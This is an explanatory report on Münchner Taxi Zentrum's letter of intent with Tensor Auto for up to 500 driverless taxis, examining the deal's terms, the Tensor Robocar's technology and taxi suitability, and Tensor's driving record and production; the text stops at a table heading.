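# The plan for 500 Tensor driverless taxis at Münchner Taxi Zentrum

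## What MTZ and Tensor agreed

On 27 October 2026, the Munich taxi operator Münchner Taxi Zentrum (MTZ) and the Californian company Tensor Auto signed a letter of intent for up to 500 self-driving taxis in German cities. MTZ would run the cars under its own brand, and Tensor, which Jay Xiao founded in 2016, would supply the technology that drives them. *Munich Taxi Company Orders 500 Robotaxis* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about self-driving cars, reports that MTZ's chief executive, Gregor Beiner, signed at the Madrid Autonomous Mobility Summit. The picture in Tensor Auto's press release of the same day, *Tensor and Münchner Taxi Zentrum Sign LOI* (2026), has "Madrid" in its file name, which is consistent with that location.

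Ten months earlier, in December 2025, a small group of German and Austrian taxi operators had travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area to ride in self-driving cars and talk to the manufacturers. According to Herger, the operators wanted to know what it would take to bring such taxis to Europe and who could supply them; whether the cars worked was hardly the issue by then. Herger counts the deal with Tensor as the first result of that trip.

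Neither company has published the letter. Most public information about its terms comes from a Reuters report, which Claims Journal published as *German Taxi Operator Deploying up to 500 Autonomous Taxis Under Deal* (2026).

### What the words mean

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays responsible, so a taxi still needs a driver on every trip. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits and brings itself to safety if something goes wrong, without a human ready to take over. IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen, notes in a report with the technology supplier Mobileye that most modern cars are at Level 1 or 2. A few production models, including the 2023 Mercedes S-Class, reach Level 3 and can take over the driving completely on the motorway under certain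 conditions.

A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. A system might cover a city centre at up to 50 km/h in sun and rain but exclude snow. IMO uses this idea to define a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, as a vehicle that carries passengers on demand and drives itself fully, but only inside a defined area. The label "Level 4" alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a taxi would be, since it can apply to a car that manages only three streets as well as to one that manages all of Munich.

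Companies usually test self-driving cars with a safety driver on board, a trained person who can take control. Dernbach (2026) reported in *Robotaxis* on 18 November that selected Uber customers could ride in a self-driving car in Munich for the first time, for now with a safety person on board.

A letter of intent is a signed statement of what the parties plan to do, and it normally obliges neither side to buy or sell. Companies tend to sign one when they agree on a direction but still have to negotiate the contract. They sometimes make individual clauses binding, typically those on confidentiality or on talks with rivals. Tensor Auto's announcement in Germany, *Tensor und das Münchner Taxi Zentrum unterzeichnen eine Absichtserklärung* (2026), uses the equivalent German word, *Absichtserklärung* (declaration of intent).

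### MTZ and Gregor Beiner

MTZ's size is hard to establish, partly because it depends on what one counts. The Reuters report in Claims Journal calls MTZ Germany's largest taxi operator but gives no fleet figure. Tensor Auto's own description of the company begins more narrowly, with the word "Munich's".

A taxi company can own cars and employ drivers, while a dispatch centre passes bookings to taxis that mostly belong to other firms, many of them tiny. A dispatch centre can therefore work with far more taxis than any one company owns. Taxi Times' *Hermann Waldner links Berlin and Munich* (2014) put the dispatch centre Taxi Berlin at 5,700 cabs, 15,000 drivers and 8 million trips a year. In Munich, providers other than MTZ dominate taxi ordering. SIXT's *Taxi in Munich* lists Taxi München eG and IsarFunk as the car-rental company's partners for local taxis in its app, but not MTZ.

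MTZ is very unlikely to be the largest in Germany by cars dispatched. The Reuters description makes sense only if it refers to cars that one company owns and runs itself. In that sense it is plausible, because so much of the German trade consists of small firms. MTZ does acquire vehicles in its own name, and electrive reported that it took delivery of ten Jaguar I-Pace electric cars in July 2018. But a delivery of ten cars eight years ago doesn't show how large the fleet is now. Without a current figure, a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether 500 driverless taxis would enlarge MTZ's business by half or multiply it several times over. This matters more than MTZ's rank, because replacing part of a fleet carries different risks from becoming a much bigger company.

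Herger writes that Beiner, who runs MTZ, is also president of the Bundesverband Taxi und Mietwagen, the German association of taxi firms and of companies that hire out cars with drivers, and chairman of the European association Taxis 4 Smart Mobility. The trade magazine Taxi Times says a Munich entrepreneur, presumably Beiner, heads the European association, which it describes as having close contact with important politicians in Europe. Beiner signed the letter for MTZ alone, though, and Reuters names no association as a party to it.

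### The terms

The table sorts the terms in the Reuters report by how firm they are. Every entry under "Stated" is a plan, because the agreement is a letter of intent.

| Subject | Stated | Conditional on | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Up to 500 self-driving taxis, with MTZ as operator | Level 4 approvals in Germany | Any minimum, dates, penalties for withdrawal |
| Place | German cities | The same approvals | Which cities, and which comes first |
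| Brand and booking | MTZ's brand and its existing dispatch platform | The same approvals | Whether other platforms may offer the cars |
| Technology | Subscription from Tensor | The same approvals | Price, duration, exclusivity, who buys the cars |
| Private buyers | An intention to explore sales in Germany | The same approvals and further talks | MTZ's role, price |
| Rest of Europe | A target of 10,000 further cars within 24 months | The car becoming available in the region | Start date, names of operators |

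The whole agreement is conditional on German approval of the car. Even if Germany approved it, a letter of intent would not usually oblige MTZ to buy any cars or Tensor to supply them.

#### Up to 500 cars

The phrase "up to 500" sets a maximum, so MTZ could put 500 cars on the road, or 40, or none, and still be within the wording. Reuters reports no commitment to a minimum, such as "at least 200" or a firm purchase of 50 with an option on 450 more, and no penalty for either side if the number stays at zero. The maximum could also change, because the companies have agreed on an intention and could agree on a larger number next year. The 500 is probably best read as the size of the business that MTZ and Tensor had in mind when they signed.

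In November 2025, before the Munich plan, the Danish car-sharing company GreenMobility (2025) announced a letter of intent with Tensor for up to 2,000 cars in Denmark, probably starting in Copenhagen. The upper figure exceeded GreenMobility's entire fleet of 1,400 electric vehicles. GreenMobility, which is listed on the Copenhagen exchange, told investors that the letter was non-binding and exploratory. The parties still had to negotiate terms, and the company gave no assurance that they would sign a final agreement "or that any vehicle deployment will occur".

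The MTZ and GreenMobility letters involve the same supplier, are less than a year apart, and both put "up to" before the number. MTZ may have obtained firmer wording than GreenMobility did, but neither MTZ nor Tensor has pointed to any binding commitment.

Herger nevertheless writes that Beiner "signed an order for 500 Tensor robotaxis", a much stronger claim than Reuters makes. An order is an offer to buy, and once the seller accepts it, the buyer owes money and the seller owes goods. Herger also drops the "up to", which made 500 a maximum. The best evidence against his version is that Tensor itself called the agreement a letter of intent, with "LOI" in its English heading and "Absichtserklärung" in its German one. A young carmaker with a firm order for 500 vehicles would have every reason to announce it as one.

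The car magazine NordiskBil exaggerated the Danish letter in the same way, writing that GreenMobility had "already ordered 2,000 Tensor vehicles" and that the American ride-hailing company Lyft had done the same. GreenMobility had not ordered any. Lyft had committed to a purchase, according to TTNews' *Lyft Plans Fleet of Hundreds of Tensor Robocars From 2027*, but of only hundreds of cars, for use on two continents.

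On 7 December 2026, the Vienna dispatch company Taxi 40100 announced a real order for just one Tensor car (APA-OTS, *Taxi 40100 bringt erstes autonomes Taxi nach Wien*, 2026). It said the car already existed, would reach Vienna within weeks or months, and would be tested on public roads with a driver aboard, because Austria has no legal framework yet for driverless taxis. MTZ has announced no such details for any of its 500 cars.

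#### German cities

MTZ is a Munich company, but the plan covers more than one German city. Reuters names none of them. Photographs in Herger show the car in Munich taxi colours at its unveiling, so Munich is the natural guess for the first city. If all 500 cars were in one city, they could provide a dense service with short waits. Splitting them equally among five cities would mean five depots and five sets of local authorities, and passengers outside Munich may never have heard of MTZ.

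#### MTZ's brand, Tensor's subscription

Passengers would see MTZ's name on the car and deal with MTZ if something went wrong. The Reuters report in Claims Journal describes a model in which taxi operators keep control of fleet operations, customer relationships and operational data, and the technology company does not run the service. Reuters also reports that taxi operators want a bigger role in the market, and that Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, plans a service in Madrid for 2027.

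Tensor would supply the driving technology by subscription, according to Reuters. That implies regular payments for as long as the cars drive themselves, instead of a single payment at the start. It is unclear whether MTZ would buy the cars, lease them or receive them as part of the same fee, which are very different commitments for a taxi company. The companies have disclosed no financial terms, including the fee, the length of the subscription and what happens to a car when the subscription ends.

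#### Booking through existing channels

The cars would join MTZ's existing dispatch platform, which takes bookings and assigns them to taxis. Passengers would book a driverless taxi the same way as any other MTZ taxi, so MTZ would not have to win customers for a new app.

It is unclear whether Tensor may also supply MTZ's competitors in Munich, and whether passengers will be able to book MTZ's cars only through MTZ. TTNews reports that Lyft will make its platform available on all Tensor vehicles. This may apply only to private owners who want their car to earn money when they don't need it. If "all" includes taxis in Germany, Lyft could send passengers to MTZ's cars, and MTZ would have less control over the customer relationship than the plan suggests.

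#### Private buyers

MTZ and Tensor will also "explore" offering the cars to private buyers in Germany, the least firm commitment in the Reuters report. The idea has more to do with Tensor's ambitions than with the taxi trade. According to Just Auto, Tensor promotes its car as the first production Level 4 vehicle for personal ownership, with a foldable steering wheel for owners who want to drive. It is unclear what MTZ would contribute to such sales. It could act as a dealer or a workshop, or let passengers try the car before they consider buying one.

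#### The target of 10,000 further cars

Tensor and MTZ also aim to place 10,000 additional cars, the largest number in the announcement, with taxi and fleet operators across Europe within 24 months of the car becoming available there. That is twenty times the 500 planned for MTZ. At an even pace, operators would have to take on about 417 cars a month, more than four-fifths of MTZ's planned total.

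It is not yet clear when the 24 months begin, so no one can hold the companies to the target. In March 2026 Tensor Auto named the European Union as one of three markets for the car, along with the United Arab Emirates and the United States, but gave no date for Europe. The companies also have not said what they mean by "available". On a generous reading, the 24 months could begin when the Vienna test car is delivered, which would put the deadline around the beginning of 2029. On a stricter reading, they begin only when operators can buy cars that they may run without a driver, and that date depends on authorities that have not signed anything.

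It is also unclear which cars would count toward the target. Tensor already had several partners when it signed with MTZ. Lyft plans to deploy hundreds of its cars in Europe and North America from 2027, GreenMobility's letter covers up to 2,000, and EVwire reports a further agreement with the mobility company Marti in Türkiye. GreenMobility operates fleets in Europe, so its cars could count. If all 2,000 arrived and counted, 8,000 would remain for operators that Tensor and MTZ have not named.

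Beiner's leadership of two associations probably matters most at this point, because their members are the kind of customers Tensor needs for those 8,000 cars. A taxi owner in Hamburg or Lyon may trust a colleague's experience more than a manufacturer's brochure. But Beiner can only recommend the car to members, and many will presumably wait to see what happens to the first few in Munich.

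## How the Tensor Robocar drives and whether it suits taxi work

The plan uses the Tensor Robocar, a luxury electric SUV whose steering wheel and pedals fold away when it drives itself. Tensor designed it mainly for private owners. Far less information is public about how well the car drives than about how it is built, and most of what is public about its technology comes from Tensor and its suppliers.

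### From sensors to steering

Many times a second, a self-driving car measures its surroundings, combines the measurements into one picture, predicts how the people and vehicles in it will move, picks a path, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Suppose a Robocar in Munich comes up behind a cyclist, and a delivery van is blocking the cyclist's way.

The Robocar senses its surroundings with lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes, which gives the precise distance and shape of the cyclist and the van, by day or night. But it can't distinguish a red light from a green one, and fog or heavy rain scatters the pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which get through fog and spray much better. It shows less detail, but the change in an echo's frequency directly gives the speed at which the cyclist is approaching or moving away. Cameras record colour and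 text, so the car depends on them for traffic lights, signs and the cyclist's outstretched arm. Low sun can dazzle them, and they judge distance less reliably than lidar.

*Tensor Level-4 personal robocar* (2026), a video report from the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, gives glare, hidden objects and objects very close to the car as the main reasons for combining all three types of sensor. More sensors under the body detect kerbs and low obstacles.

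Software then merges the measurements, which works only if it has the exact direction of every sensor. An error of half a degree shifts an object 100 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, enough for the software to place a cyclist in the wrong lane. VinFast, the Vietnamese carmaker that builds the Robocar, calibrates the sensors at its factory, according to AutoPro's *Nhà máy VinFast Hải Phòng chính thức sản xuất xe tự lái* (2026).

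The cyclist will probably swing left around the van but might also stop. The software has to find a path that is safe in both cases. It can slow down and stay behind, or overtake with the 1.5 metres of clearance that German traffic law requires in towns.

The car keeps moving while all this happens, covering 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second at 50 km/h. The chip designer Arm, whose technology is in the Robocar's processors, treats the delay between light reaching a camera and the steering responding as the central engineering challenge. Sharper sensors make this harder because they produce more data. Arm gives the cameras' resolution as 17 megapixels and the lidar's output as 25.6 million beams a second. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *8颗英伟达芯片+5激光雷达！美国L4级自动驾驶汽车在越南量产* that the sensors produce more than 53 gigabits of data a second in total.

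### Stopping safely after a fault

In an ordinary car, the driver can compensate for some faults, for example by pushing harder on the pedal if the brake booster fails. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that, so it must still be able to steer and brake after any single fault. Engineers call such a design fail-operational.

When Tensor (2025) unveiled the Robocar, it said it had duplicated systems including power, communications and control. A second power supply keeps the computers and brakes working if the first fails, and a second data link carries commands if a cable breaks. The computers steer and brake by electrical signal, so the controls also need a backup. If one steering motor fails, another has to turn the wheels.

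The car's response should depend on the fault. If a camera is dirty, washing the lens and driving more slowly may be enough. If a main computer fails, the remaining hardware has to drive the car to a safe place, stop it and switch on the hazard lights. Stopping in the lane is simpler, but it leaves passengers in traffic and may block a tram or an ambulance. Tensor's launch release lists the duplicated parts but doesn't explain how the car finds a stopping place or how far it can drive on its backup systems.

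Duplicate components protect best against faults that affect only one of them, such as a broken cable. If two computers run the same software, one programming mistake can disable both.

### The production specification

Tensor published new figures in December 2026, after production had started. The table sets them beside older ones.

| | Production car | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lidars | 5 | 5 |
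| Cameras | 17 exterior | 37 |
| Radars | 6 | 11 |
| Computing | Eight Nvidia Thor chips, more than 8,000 trillion operations a second | 8,000 trillion operations a second |
| Battery | 112 kWh | Not given |
| Range | About 400 km | 250 miles (about 400 km) |
| Electrical system | 845 volts | Not given |
| Fast charging | 20 to 80% in about 10 minutes | 10 to 80% in 20 minutes |

The production figures come from APA-OTS and 凤凰网. The earlier figures come from Tensor's launch release and, for range and charging, Supercar Blondie's *Californian robotaxi company Tensor set to sell fully autonomous cars by 2027*.

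#### Did Tensor remove sensors?

The car seems to have lost 20 cameras and five radars between launch and production. A change in counting probably explains much of the drop in cameras. The new figure covers only exterior cameras, while the launch figure wasn't limited to them, and the Robocar also has cameras inside. Its voice assistant uses them, and *Tensor Level-4 personal robocar* mentions individual cabin cameras for video calls.

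Tensor's chief business officer, Hugo Fozzati, still speaks of more than 100 sensors in the announcement that APA-OTS carried. The launch list has 118 sensors. Without 20 of the cameras and five of the radars, 93 would remain. Either some of those 25 sensors are still in the car, or Tensor added others, or Fozzati repeated an old number.

Twenty cameras would be a lot for a five-seat cabin, though, and the word "exterior" cannot explain the difference in radar counts, because Tensor applies it only to the cameras. Some carmakers fit small radars in the cabin to detect a child left behind, so a different way of counting may explain the radar figures too, but that is a guess. If Tensor removed hardware, it probably did so after February 2026, when its joint announcement with Arm still listed 37 cameras and 11 radars.

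Results from a prototype with 11 radars would not necessarily hold for a production car with six, although a car with fewer sensors can still drive well. MTZ therefore has good reason to ask for a list of every sensor and its position.

#### Computing and charging

Counts of the processor cores also differ, with 凤凰网 giving 144 and Arm giving 433. Arm's figure presumably includes small controllers elsewhere in the car, since Flaherty, in *First personal robocar*, describes the more than 400 cores as "distributed". The figure of 8,000 trillion operations a second measures the computer's capacity, not the quality of its driving software.

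Charging from 20 to 80% adds about 67 kWh. Doing that in ten minutes takes an average of about 400 kW, which is a very high rate. The 845-volt system helps because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and so less heat. The charger must also be powerful enough. At 150 kW, the same charge would take at least 27 minutes. If the battery was the same size, the older charging figure corresponds to an average of about 235 kW, so Tensor has either improved the car or assumed a stronger charger.

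Based on the estimated range, those 67 kWh would last for about 240 km, or less in cold weather. Tensor also lists autonomous charging as a feature, which would matter to a taxi company with no driver to plug the car in.

### Fast and slow reasoning

Tensor describes its driving software as two systems, with names taken from psychology. System 1 reacts quickly and was trained to imitate expert drivers. System 2 is meant to reason through rare and complicated scenes. It is a visual language model, a type of software related to chatbots that processes images as well as text.

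System 1 handles routine tasks such as keeping a safe distance from a cyclist. If a police officer is waving cars through a red light near the Oktoberfest, System 2 is better suited. System 1 learned by imitation, which works best when a situation resembles the training examples, and few of those will contain such a scene. System 2 uses a visual language model, which can draw on broader training about uniforms and gestures, but it is slower and such models sometimes make mistakes with great confidence. How well the car copes therefore depends heavily on when System 2 takes over and what the car does in the meantime, neither of which Tensor explained at the launch.

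The company contrasts this approach with older software that follows written rules. The Robocar's perception, prediction and planning are all trained on real and simulated data, which may help the car cope with situations that no programmer thought of. This training also makes the software harder to check by reading it, so evidence from actual driving matters more.

#### Driving without detailed maps

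Many self-driving cars use high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within centimetres. The software uses these maps to anticipate the road ahead, but someone has to make them and update them after every set of roadworks. 凤凰网 reports that the Robocar's system does not have to rely on them. That wording does not rule out using a detailed map where one exists.

If the car can find its way without a detailed map, as claimed, Tensor could prepare it for a second German city faster than a competitor that must survey every street first. Tensor would still need evidence that the car drives safely there, and MTZ would still need an approved operating area.

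#### Computing on board

凤凰网 reports that all the AI calculations take place in the car, so the Robocar doesn't need a distant data centre to recognise a pedestrian. Losing mobile signal in a tunnel should not affect its braking. But as a taxi, it would need a connection for bookings and for contact with the technical supervisor, who monitors driverless vehicles from outside.

Tensor also promises private owners that their location and other records stay on the vehicle. MTZ could hardly run a taxi service that way, because its dispatch platform needs each car's position and the taxi company keeps operational data under the plan. The fleet version will need different data settings from the private car, or at least a different privacy promise.

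### What Tensor has shown of the driving

Tensor claims that the car handles night, glare, fog and rain "with confidence", but neither the launch release nor the December specifications include measured results. Such results would give the distance the car drove without human help, where and in what weather it drove, how often someone had to intervene, how many collisions occurred, and which hardware and software the car used.

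APA-OTS describes the Robocar as driving in defined zones in the United States without a safety driver, but the announcement names no zone and gives no starting date or distance. The claim appears under the technical specifications and probably describes what Tensor designed the car to do. Tensor ran driverless taxis in China under its earlier name, AutoX, but results from that fleet would not show how this car performs.

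Some of the Robocar's cabin features and its crash safety remain hard to judge. The reporter in *I Got an Early Look at the Tensor Robocar* did not see the voice commands for the windows, boot and air conditioning work during a demonstration, although a Tensor promotional video shows the idea. Tensor designed the car to earn top American crash-test ratings, but independent crash tests would have to confirm that it does.

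### The folding wheel and a trip to the airport

Tensor developed the folding steering wheel with Autoliv, a large supplier of airbags and seat belts. The airbag in the wheel protects a human driver. When the wheel is folded away, an airbag in the instrument panel takes over, as Chakraborty explains in *Tensor's world's first personal robocar rolling into CES 2026!*. Someone can therefore sit in the driver's seat while the car drives itself.

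Where the car has permission for Level 4, the wheel and pedals can stay folded away. Elsewhere, a human has to drive, either unaided or with Level 2 assistance. Automotive Dive describes the same choice between taking the wheel and using "assisted driving". According to Herger, the retractable wheel keeps the Robocar usable outside its operational design domain. That is true for a private owner, who is in the car and can take over, but not for a driverless taxi.

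Munich Airport is about 30 km north-east of the city centre, well beyond the city boundary. Early driverless services often cover only a small area. Uber's Munich pilot, for example, is limited to the north of the city, as Autohaus reports in *Uber startet Pilotprojekt*. MTZ's approved operating area could cover all of Munich but exclude the motorway and the airport.

The owner of a private Robocar could let it drive to the edge of the area, then unfold the wheel and drive on to the airport terminal, perhaps with Level 2 assistance on the motorway. An MTZ taxi making the same trip would reach the edge with no driver on board. The passenger might not have a driving licence or might have been drinking, and Level 2 assistance also requires a driver. The technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the car from outside, but neither amounts to driving it to the airport.

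MTZ would have to avoid sending a driverless taxi on a trip that leaves the approved operating area. Before the trip, its dispatch platform could check the whole route and send a taxi with a driver if any part lies outside the area. It would need a similar check when a passenger changes the destination on the way or a closed road forces a detour across the boundary. Passengers could in theory change taxis at the boundary, but this would be inconvenient, especially with luggage or a flight to catch.

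The manual mode could still be useful to MTZ. An employee could drive a Robocar to a workshop or between two approved areas that don't touch. MTZ could even use it as an ordinary taxi with a driver, if German rules for dual-mode vehicles allow this. *Tensor Level-4 personal robocar* describes a wheel and pedals that pop out on demand, so MTZ would need to lock them on driverless trips to prevent a passenger in the front seat from using them.

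### The car as a taxi

The Robocar should make a comfortable taxi for one to four adults with modest luggage. It looks much less suitable for larger groups, wheelchair users and anyone who relies on a driver's help.

#### Finding the passenger

The Robocar may have difficulty identifying its passenger in a crowd, where a taxi driver could phone, look around or wave. It has four exterior displays that can signal to pedestrians, according to Flaherty, and 凤凰网 reports that people can hail it with a wave or tell it where to park. This works well for an owner outside a house, but outside Munich's main station dozens of people may be waiting and several of them waving. MTZ could show a booking code on the displays and ask the passenger to confirm it in the app, but a blind passenger would need a sound or some other signal.

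The Robocar also needs more kerb space to stop than a Mercedes E-Class, a common German taxi. It is about 5.5 metres long, roughly half a metre longer than the E-Class, so ten Robocars standing bumper to bumper take up about as much kerb as eleven E-Classes.

#### Getting in

The front doors open in the usual direction, but the rear doors are hinged at the back. Opening both gives passengers a wide entrance, which can make it easier to sit down. In a narrow gap, though, the two doors can enclose a person standing between them, and a rear door that opens into a cycle lane is as dangerous as any other. A driver would normally warn passengers about cyclists and check that the doors are shut, but in the Robocar the sensors and locks would have to do both.

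The Robocar has five seats, no more than an ordinary taxi, despite its length. If MTZ allows passengers in the driver's seat, a driverless Robocar could carry five people, one more than with a driver, but a family of six would still need a van.

#### Luggage and wheelchairs

The *Suitable Vehicle List for Taxis and Hackneys* (2026) from Ireland's taxi regulator, the National Transport Authority, includes criteria for shoulder width, luggage capacity, rear legroom, seat height and space for a folded wheelchair. The list has no force in Germany, but its criteria are useful for assessing any new taxi model. APA-OTS, 凤凰网 and AutoPro give none of these measurements for the Robocar, only its length and number of seats. A long car often has a large boot, but MTZ would need to test it with real suitcases. With no driver to help, passengers would also have to lift their own luggage and remember to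 take it out.

A folded wheelchair in the boot helps only passengers who can move to a car seat and have someone to load the chair. Others need to ride in their wheelchair, and Tensor's published specifications mention no ramp or place to secure one. The British manufacturer LEVC built its TX taxi to carry passengers in their wheelchairs. LEVC's *City Accessibility* describes a shallow ramp, a seat that swivels out of the car and controls with braille labels. Unless Tensor develops an accessible version, MTZ will have to keep other vehicles for these passengers and drivers to help them.

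#### Cleaning

The Robocar can clean its own sensors. The News Wheel's *Tensor Moves to California and Unveils Plan to Sell Fully Autonomous Cars* lists 13 small wipers, 30 washer nozzles and heating elements. Tensor says this equipment lets private owners manage without daily technician visits. It should be equally useful in a Munich winter, when road salt could cover a lens within minutes. Someone still has to refill the washer fluid.

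A taxi carries many strangers a day, and without a driver nobody notices a spilled drink or a forgotten phone at the end of a trip. Cabin cameras could alert MTZ before the next passenger gets in. However, the Robocar has physical camera covers and switches that turn off the microphones. These are sensible in a private car, but if taxi passengers could use them too, a closed cover might hide a mess from MTZ until the next passenger got in.

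## Whether Tensor can deliver the cars

By early December 2026, Tensor had started building the Robocar but had not yet delivered one to a customer. MTZ would be relying on a company that has worked on self-driving cars for ten years but has no experience selling them. Production began within the year Tensor had promised, but it is much less certain how fast the factory will build the cars and when any would reach Munich.

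### From AutoX to Tensor

Jianxiong (Jay) Xiao, a former Princeton professor who worked on computer vision and robotics, founded the company in San Jose in 2016 as AutoX. It got its first Californian permit to test self-driving cars in February 2017, according to Lyft (2025). In 2018 AutoX began a delivery service with self-driving cars in San Jose, which handled more than 1,000 orders before the Covid lockdown ended it.

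AutoX entered China in 2019. In January 2021 it launched a robotaxi service in Shenzhen with no safety driver, Washabaugh reported in *AutoX Unveils Full Self-Driving System Powered by NVIDIA DRIVE*, a post on the blog of its chip supplier. But the market research firm IDTechEx says AutoX began driverless tests in early 2021 and started a passenger programme later. Either way, Shenzhen is the best evidence that Xiao's company can run taxis with nobody at the wheel. In February 2022 AutoX presented a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, which IDTechEx described as ready for deployment.

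In August 2025 the company said it had begun winding down in China "several years ago", which must have been fairly soon after it presented the 1,000 cars. It closed its Chinese offices and dropped the AutoX name, saying it wanted to focus on the Tensor brand and on cars for private owners. MTZ has reason to ask how long the company's return to taxis will last, because MTZ's cars would depend on Tensor's subscription. If Tensor left Europe as AutoX left China, MTZ could end up with several hundred large cars that need drivers.

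### Questions about Chinese links

When Tensor unveiled the Robocar in August 2025, it did not mention AutoX or China. The technology site The Verge found the connection to AutoX in a trademark application. Its article, which Self Driving Cars 360 republished as *Tensor wants to be the first company to sell you a 'robocar'*, lists the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba among AutoX's investors. The US government restricts Chinese software in vehicles, and The Verge thought AutoX had probably spun off its American team to get around those rules. A Tensor spokesperson did not answer The Verge's questions about AutoX.

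Tensor replied in a statement that it had been American since its founding and that its US employees control it (Hawkins, 2025). It said that investors from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States hold a "significant majority", and that it had divested everything that operated under the AutoX brand in China.

The history partly supports the company, since AutoX worked in California for about three years before it entered China. The Verge only inferred the motive, and the trademark application shows only that the two names are connected, which the company now acknowledges. But a "significant majority" does not rule out a Chinese minority, and the statement did not mention Dongfeng or Alibaba, which may still hold their shares or may have sold them. It is also unclear who received the Chinese business and whether any software went with it.

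The risk to MTZ is mostly indirect. If American authorities decided that the Robocar contained restricted software, Tensor would lose its home market and Lyft's American fleet. More of the early cars might then be available for Europe, but Tensor would have less money. MTZ could reduce the uncertainty by asking Tensor for a list of its shareholders and a record of where engineers wrote the software.

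### The driving record

#### Permits in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides who may test self-driving cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who may carry passengers in them.

California's DMV allowed AutoX to test without a safety driver in July 2020. Butcher (2020), in *AutoX granted Driverless Permit by California DMV*, counts it as the third company with such a permit, while Tensor calls the permit the "second-ever". Lyft describes it as the second permit for passenger vehicles, which explains the difference. Nuro had received a permit a few months earlier, but it makes small delivery vehicles.

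MOVEMNT's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* lists Tensor, under its old name AutoX, among six companies with driverless test permits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that its permit to test with a safety driver was also under the old name in March 2025. By 23 October 2026, California DMV (2026) listed Tensor Auto among 26 companies that may test with a safety driver. The DMV lists driverless permits separately, and that list would show whether Tensor still has one.

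Tensor's passenger operation in California looks very small. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists AutoX as holding a "Drivered Pilot" permit, which covers passenger rides with a safety driver on board. In October 2025 Tensor still lacked the CPUC permit for a public service without a safety driver, which only Waymo had, according to Claims Journal's *Lyft Plans Fleet of Hundreds of Tensor Robocars Starting in 2027*. Platform Aeronaut's *Tensor Auto*, which tracks CPUC filings, shows a single Tensor vehicle, with a driver, for the second quarter of 2026.

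A single car with a driver seems to conflict with the announcement from Vienna, which described the Robocar as driving without a safety driver in defined zones in the US. Both could be true if the zones are in another state or on private land, or if the tests carry no passengers.

#### What a disengagement count can show

Companies that test self-driving cars in California report each year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged. A car disengages when it leaves self-driving mode during a test, either because the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it.

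AutoX did well on this measure. In the year to November 2020 it averaged 20,367 miles between disengagements, behind only Waymo with 29,945 and Cruise with 28,520 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). For 2021 AutoX reported about 50,100 miles and one disengagement, the best ratio of any company. *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, quotes an analyst named Jeffs, who advised taking this with "a pinch of salt" because one more disengagement would have halved the result.

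Luck alone could explain the apparent improvement between the two years. If the cars had not improved and still disengaged once every 20,367 miles on average, the expected number of disengagements over 50,100 miles would be λ = 50,100 / 20,367, or about 2.5. If disengagements happen at random, the probability of at most one would then be e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), or about 30%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 2021 result runs from one disengagement in 9,000 miles to one in almost two million.

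AutoX's 2021 distance, about 80,600 km, is also short for a taxi business. If 500 taxis each drove 200 km a day, they would cover more than that in a single day. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives a total of nine million miles for all companies in the year to November 2023, and AutoX's distance is about half a percent of that. More than a third of those miles were driverless. IDTechEx found that AutoX had registered 44 cars for testing in California but recorded miles with only seven.

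Even over many test miles, counting disengagements, or handovers to the safety driver, would be a flawed way to judge Tensor's cars. A company can keep its count low by choosing easy streets, and a cautious safety driver can raise it by taking over early. A harmless handover counts the same as one that prevents a crash. California's reports also leave out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as MOVEMNT notes. In Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020), Waymo objects that the measure gives no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Kyle Vogt, who founded Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

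The counts are still useful as a warning. A car that needs help every few miles is not ready to drive with nobody on board, and a company that reports few miles has shown little on Californian roads. AutoX's results for 2020 and 2021 show that its cars could cover long distances under supervision, but those were older cars, and the results leave out collisions, which companies report to the DMV separately.

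### VinFast's part in production

Tensor designs the car and develops its software. VinFast builds the car at its complex on Cát Hải island in Hai Phong, where it presses the body panels, welds and paints the body, assembles the car and calibrates the sensors. VOV's *Mẫu xe tự lái Tensor Robocar sản xuất ở nhà máy VinFast* (2026) describes VinFast as a contract manufacturer of the hardware. MarkLines' *VinFast highlights Tensor partnership while advancing L4 autonomous roadmap* (2026) says VinFast is also responsible for industrialisation, which means turning a prototype into a car that a factory can build repeatedly at consistent quality. The companies had tested prototypes in several regions by March 2026.

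Having VinFast build the Robocar spares Tensor one of the most common causes of failure among new carmakers, which is having to build a factory while learning mass production. It also makes Tensor dependent on a partner with other priorities. AutoPro reports that the Hai Phong plant will build the Robocar alongside VinFast's own electric cars, and VinFast has its own Level 4 plans. If VinFast needs the workers or the paint shop for its own models, Tensor has no other factory to use.

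Automotive Dive lists ZF, Bosch, Continental, Autoliv and several chipmakers among the car's suppliers. Each car has eight Nvidia Thor chips and five lidars, so MTZ's 500 taxis alone would need 4,000 chips and 2,500 lidars. A shortage of one component can delay an otherwise complete car.

Production started on 28 November 2026, and Tensor announced it on 7 December. Europa Press' *Tensor Robocar alcanza la fase de inicio de producción (SOP)* (2026) carries the announcement in Spanish. Start of production (SOP) means that the line has begun to make cars for sale, though not necessarily at full speed. Factories usually build a new model slowly at first while they look for faults. AutoPro, 凤凰网 and 蕃新聞's *方向盤可收折！越南 VinFast 啟動自駕車量產 最快明年初交車* (2026) report the start without giving the number of cars VinFast has built.

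### Promised and actual dates

The table follows Tensor's timetable from the unveiling to the start of production.

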